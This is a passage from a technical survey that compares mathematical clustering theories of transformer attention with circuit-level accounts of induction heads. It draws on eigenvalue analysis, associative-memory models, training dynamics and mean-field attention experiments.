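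The usual measure of clustering does not detect the circuit because the marks have their own directions. Ignoring positions, B's state after the first layer is B + ΦA, and the last A's state is A + ΦC. If all these vectors have length one and are at right angles, the two states have a cosine similarity of 0, while the two A's have a similarity of 0.5. A histogram of similarities would therefore show the two A's as the related pair, and would not show the connection between the last A and B that determines the prediction.

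The last A's query scores 1 with B's key, but B's query would score 0 with the last A's key even without a mask, because the last A carries the mark ΦC, not ΦB. The second head's QK matrix is therefore not symmetric. It also differs from the OV matrix, so this kind of induction head violates both conditions for the interaction energy.

### Copying and attraction

Circuit research and clustering theory are most alike in how they treat the OV matrix. Tong and colleagues consider one eigenvector of this matrix, with eigenvalue λ. Suppose the attended token has a component w_j along this eigenvector and the receiving token has a component w_i. If the receiving token gives all its attention to the attended token, one step changes w_i to w_i + λw_j. With w_i = 1 and w_j = 2, the new component is 2 for λ = 0.5 and 0 for λ = −0.5.

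A positive eigenvalue thus adds some of the attended token to the receiver, which circuit researchers call copying and clustering theorists call attraction. A negative eigenvalue moves the receiver away from the attended token. In the sphere model, tokens repel each other if V is minus the identity. The corresponding circuit is a suppression head, which lowers the score of a word it attends to. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, a set of online notes, describes it as having the opposite sign from a copying head.

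But the two fields compute eigenvalues of different matrices. Clustering theorems concern the OV matrix W_O W_V itself, which turns one token's state into a change in another's. Elhage and colleagues use the longer product

W_U W_O W_V W_E,

where W_E turns tokens into their starting vectors and W_U turns final states into scores. Each entry of this product gives the effect of attending to one token on the score of another. Moving the first factor of a product to the end does not change its nonzero eigenvalues, so copying depends on the eigenvalues of W_O W_V W_E W_U. These match the eigenvalues of W_O W_V, up to a constant, if W_E W_U is a multiple of the identity, but training does not impose this.

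A head can copy perfectly even when every eigenvalue of its OV matrix is zero. Suppose a state has two entries, where the first stores the token and the final matrix reads the second. A head that copies the first entry into the second has an OV matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Both eigenvalues are zero, so their signs indicate neither attraction nor repulsion. A head that writes to a separate subspace, as in the circuit above, works this way.

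Tong and colleagues' argument that DiffEqFormer's last layer has induction heads faces a similar problem, because it relies partly on positive eigenvalues of the QK matrix. Positive QK eigenvalues make a token attend to tokens like itself, so the last A would attend to the first A instead of to B. For an induction head, the relevant product also includes the OV matrix of the previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues computed this product for their induction heads and found that its eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, as their explanation requires.

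"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" classifies 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads because the eigenvalues of their OV circuits are mostly positive. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The paper treats positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its last entry is negative, so attending to the second token lowers that token's own score. DiffEqFormer has both positive and negative OV eigenvalues. Trained heads evidently include both attraction and repulsion, so a theory that gives every head an identity OV matrix leaves out the repulsion.

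### Memories stored in the weights

Bietti and colleagues also explain how the induction circuit forms. They describe the weight matrices as associative memories, which return one vector when given another. These memories persist after training, whereas the stored patterns in the Hopfield account are the tokens of the prompt and change with every input.

The sum of the matrices v₁u₁ᵀ and v₂u₂ᵀ stores a rule that turns u₁ into v₁ and u₂ into v₂. Multiplying this sum by u₁ gives v₁ plus an error proportional to the dot product of u₁ and u₂. For random unit vectors in 128 dimensions, the size that Bietti and colleagues used, this dot product is typically about 0.09, so one matrix can hold many pairs. The induction circuit needs three such matrices.

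| Matrix | What it stores |
|---|---|
| Key matrix of the first head | Which position comes after each position |
| Key matrix of the second head | Which token each "preceded by" mark refers to |
| Output matrix of the second head | Which score to raise for each copied token |

Bietti and colleagues tested each memory separately by measuring how often its matrix's strongest response to an input was correct. They trained small models on sequences of characters with the same statistics as Shakespeare, but gave each sequence its own rule, such as the trigger "t" always being followed by "s". A two-layer model predicted the character after a repeated trigger with over 99 percent accuracy if the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95 percent if they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55 percent. With fixed triggers, the induction head worked only for characters that had been triggers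 in training, because the second memory's matrix had no entry for the others.

Bietti and colleagues also froze some matrices during training to find out which had to be learned first. Training the key matrices had no effect until the output matrix had learned its associations. At the start, attention is almost uniform, so the second head receives an average of the whole context. When a trigger repeats, that context always contains the correct character, while other characters appear only sometimes. Over many sequences, the output matrix can therefore learn which score to raise. Better attention reduces the loss only after that, so the second head's keys improve next and the first head's keys last. In a simplified setting, they prove that three gradient steps in this order are enough to form the circuit.

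*On the Emergence of Induction Heads* treats this learning process as a dynamical system. It studies a two-layer model that starts with all weights at zero and learns from data with no preferred directions. If each item is a vector with 64 entries, the model has about 115,000 parameters, but the researchers prove that training changes them along only 19 directions. In experiments, only three grew large. These three make each label attend to the item before it, make the query find the right label, and output that label. When the researchers trained only these three, the induction head appeared slightly sooner. The researchers also prove that the time it takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples that time.

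Dynamical methods can therefore explain a specific circuit. This theory follows weights with known roles over the course of training, whereas the clustering theorems follow token states through the layers. It still relies on strong assumptions, namely that the architecture keeps the outputs of different layers completely separate and that the model has no feed-forward blocks.

Bietti and colleagues encode each token's absolute position. One of their theorems implies that the circuit's association between neighboring positions weakens roughly in proportion to the position, so it is about ten times weaker at position 200 than at position 20. The circuit can then miss patterns late in a text. Wang and Sato prove that a model can avoid this problem by encoding relative position instead, because the first head then learns to attend to the previous token equally strongly at every position.

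They also calculate which successor gets the higher score when the same token has been followed by two different ones. If the first successor is at position 20 and neither token-successor pair appeared in the training data, then in their idealized model the later successor scores higher up to position 27, and the first scores higher after that. This happens because the first head's attention is not perfectly sharp and spreads over more tokens later in the text. No measure of energy or clustering gives a prediction this specific.

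Training also teaches a model how likely each word is to follow another. In Wang and Sato's construction, the feed-forward block stores these probabilities, and the model adds their logarithms to the scores from the induction head. This lowers the score of a continuation with a stored probability of 0.1 by 2.3, so a familiar phrase can override a pattern in the prompt. Pairs of words are much simpler than facts about the world, but the example shows why a theory without feed-forward blocks explains little about factual recall.

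### When average attention is enough

The sphere model might fail on A B C A because identity weights are too crude, not because it describes tokens collectively. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) built a collective description from trained weights in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. For every head, they measured how much attention one token gives another on average over a large collection of web pages, using the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up about two thirds of the text.

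They then predicted how each token's average state changes through the layers. They started from the embeddings and repeatedly applied the average attention and the model's feed-forward blocks, without running the model on any text. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual states, after subtracting the mean state, was 0.91 in GPT-2, 0.83 in Gemma-2 2B and 0.82 in Qwen-3-14B. A version that ignored context reached 0.80, 0.69 and 0.52, so including average attention improved the predictions in all three models, though much of GPT-2's result did not depend on it. The predictions were less accurate for two Llama models, mainly because applying a feed-forward block to an average state poorly approximates the average of its outputs.

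Adler and colleagues tested whether a model needs more than average attention. They took Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at many points in training, and replaced each head's output with a prediction based on the tokens in the prompt, regardless of their order. In checkpoints from roughly the first 100 training steps, this hardly changed the loss. Over those steps, the models' loss fell by more than three nats, meaning they came to give the correct token about 20 times as much probability.

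In all three model sizes, replacing attention with its average started to increase the loss at about step 128. The gap kept widening through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in these models. At the end of training, the larger models had lower losses, but all three sizes did about equally well with averaged attention. The advantage of a larger model therefore comes mostly from the information that averaging removes.

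The early success is less impressive because the heads had not yet learned to be selective. A typical head's attention to different tokens initially varied by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with more than 20 by the end of training. The experiment also replaced attention only at positions with frequent tokens, and the growing gap includes every kind of context-dependent computation, not just induction. Even so, the experiment shows that a description without token order stops working well in a real model soon after training starts.

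Adler and colleagues also looked for heads worth studying by ranking GPT-2's heads by how far their outputs on ordinary text departed from the average's prediction. Heads that other researchers had linked to learning from context clustered near the top. They then used the same measure to choose heads for function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its state. These worked about as well as vectors from heads that researchers had selected by intervening on the model, and their measure needed only one forward pass. The ranking does not show how the heads connect, so someone would still have to discover that an induction head uses information written by an earlier head.

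### Explaining particular outputs

Circuit analysis can explain individual mistakes from the weights alone. Elhage and colleagues found heads in their one-layer models that complete phrases such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK matrix determines how strongly "in" or "at" attends to "keep", and the OV matrix determines which words "keep" makes more likely, regardless of which word is attending to it. A head that promotes both correct phrases must therefore also promote the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

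*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examines why Llama-2-7b sometimes repeats an item in a list of alternatives. The model's induction heads attended strongly to the item's repeated mention in sentences where the model should repeat it, but not in control sentences. They did so most strongly when the wording of the two lists matched. This attention pattern depends on word order, which the idealized clustering model cannot represent. The paper's evidence is attention patterns, although earlier research had selected these heads by their causal effect.

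Attribution graphs trace how a model's internal features contribute to one particular output. The standard method holds the attention weights fixed, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment, so it shows what information passed through a head but not why the head attended to those positions. Explaining that requires a separate analysis of the queries and keys. An energy function computed from the queries and keys does not explain the head's attention either, because it takes them as given and does not show which earlier computation produced them.

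Several other studies examine how heads specialize. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a two-layer model with nine heads per layer showed no specialized heads at training step 120. By step 200, when the loss had dropped, heads in the first layer attended to the previous token and heads in the second performed induction. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar division between layers in a model that compresses keys and values into one shared representation. Previous-token heads appeared in layers 1 to 5, while all five induction heads were in layer 12. The paper hypothesizes that the shared representation makes it efficient for induction heads to be in the same layer.

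Induction heads can also use partial matches. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows a second-layer head that distributes its attention according to how well each earlier context matches the current one. This resembles Hopfield retrieval with a moderate β, where the output is a weighted average of several patterns. The Hopfield account could describe how sharply such a head concentrates its attention on the best matches, but explaining why the keys represent contexts requires the circuit account.

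Some physics-inspired designs succeed at induction by adding the missing link between neighboring tokens. *Momentum Attention* (2026) includes the difference between the current query and the previous one, Q_t − Q_{t−1}, which gives a single layer the information a previous-token head normally provides. Nunley improved copying in an oscillator model by coupling each token to the successor of the token it attends to. Both added terms relate neighboring positions in the text, not successive layers, so the improvement does not come from treating depth as time.

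### Can general laws complement circuits?

Isobe and colleagues describe their theory as complementary to circuit research, which studies particular trained models in microscopic detail. Their theory describes how the whole distribution of tokens changes, much as thermodynamics predicts the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. A large model has thousands of attention heads, so even if we could explain each one completely, we might not know how the model as a whole responds to longer prompts. Rigollet addresses that kind of question directly with a threshold for β.

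Averages work in thermodynamics because quantities such as pressure stay the same when two molecules trade places. In a language model such details often matter, since exchanging B and C in the sequence A B C A changes the correct prediction. The results from Pythia suggest that these details matter more as training continues. A law about average similarity may therefore be correct but give no information about the next word.

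Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit methods probably cover only a small part of a large language model, because many attention heads interact with the feed-forward blocks, which those methods leave out. A circuit for one behavior also gives no general rule for how fast information spreads among tokens.

The claim that the approaches are complementary is therefore strongest for questions about many tokens or heads at once, such as how much mixing to expect at a given prompt length. Adler and colleagues also give it practical support, since they used an average to decide which heads to examine. The claim is much weaker for questions about a particular output. To support it there, a theorist would have to derive a constraint on circuits from a general law, for example by predicting how many layers can separate a previous-token head from an induction head before mixing erases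 the information the first head wrote. The clustering theorems do not yet yield such predictions.

The table rates the theories of clustering in ordinary attention. "Compatible" means that a theory allows the phenomenon but does not imply it in the form seen in trained models.

| Phenomenon | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from earlier text | Missed | The idealized model ignores token order, and attraction leads to the matching token instead of its successor |
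| Head specialization | Missed | Most theorems have one head and take its weights as given |
| Attention to the first token | Compatible | Under a causal mask, tokens can converge to the first one, but many trained heads attend to it and copy almost nothing |
| Over-mixing | Predicted | Attention tends to make token states more alike, although other parts of the model can reverse this |
| Factual recall | Missed | Most theorems omit the feed-forward blocks, where the associative-memory account places knowledge from training |
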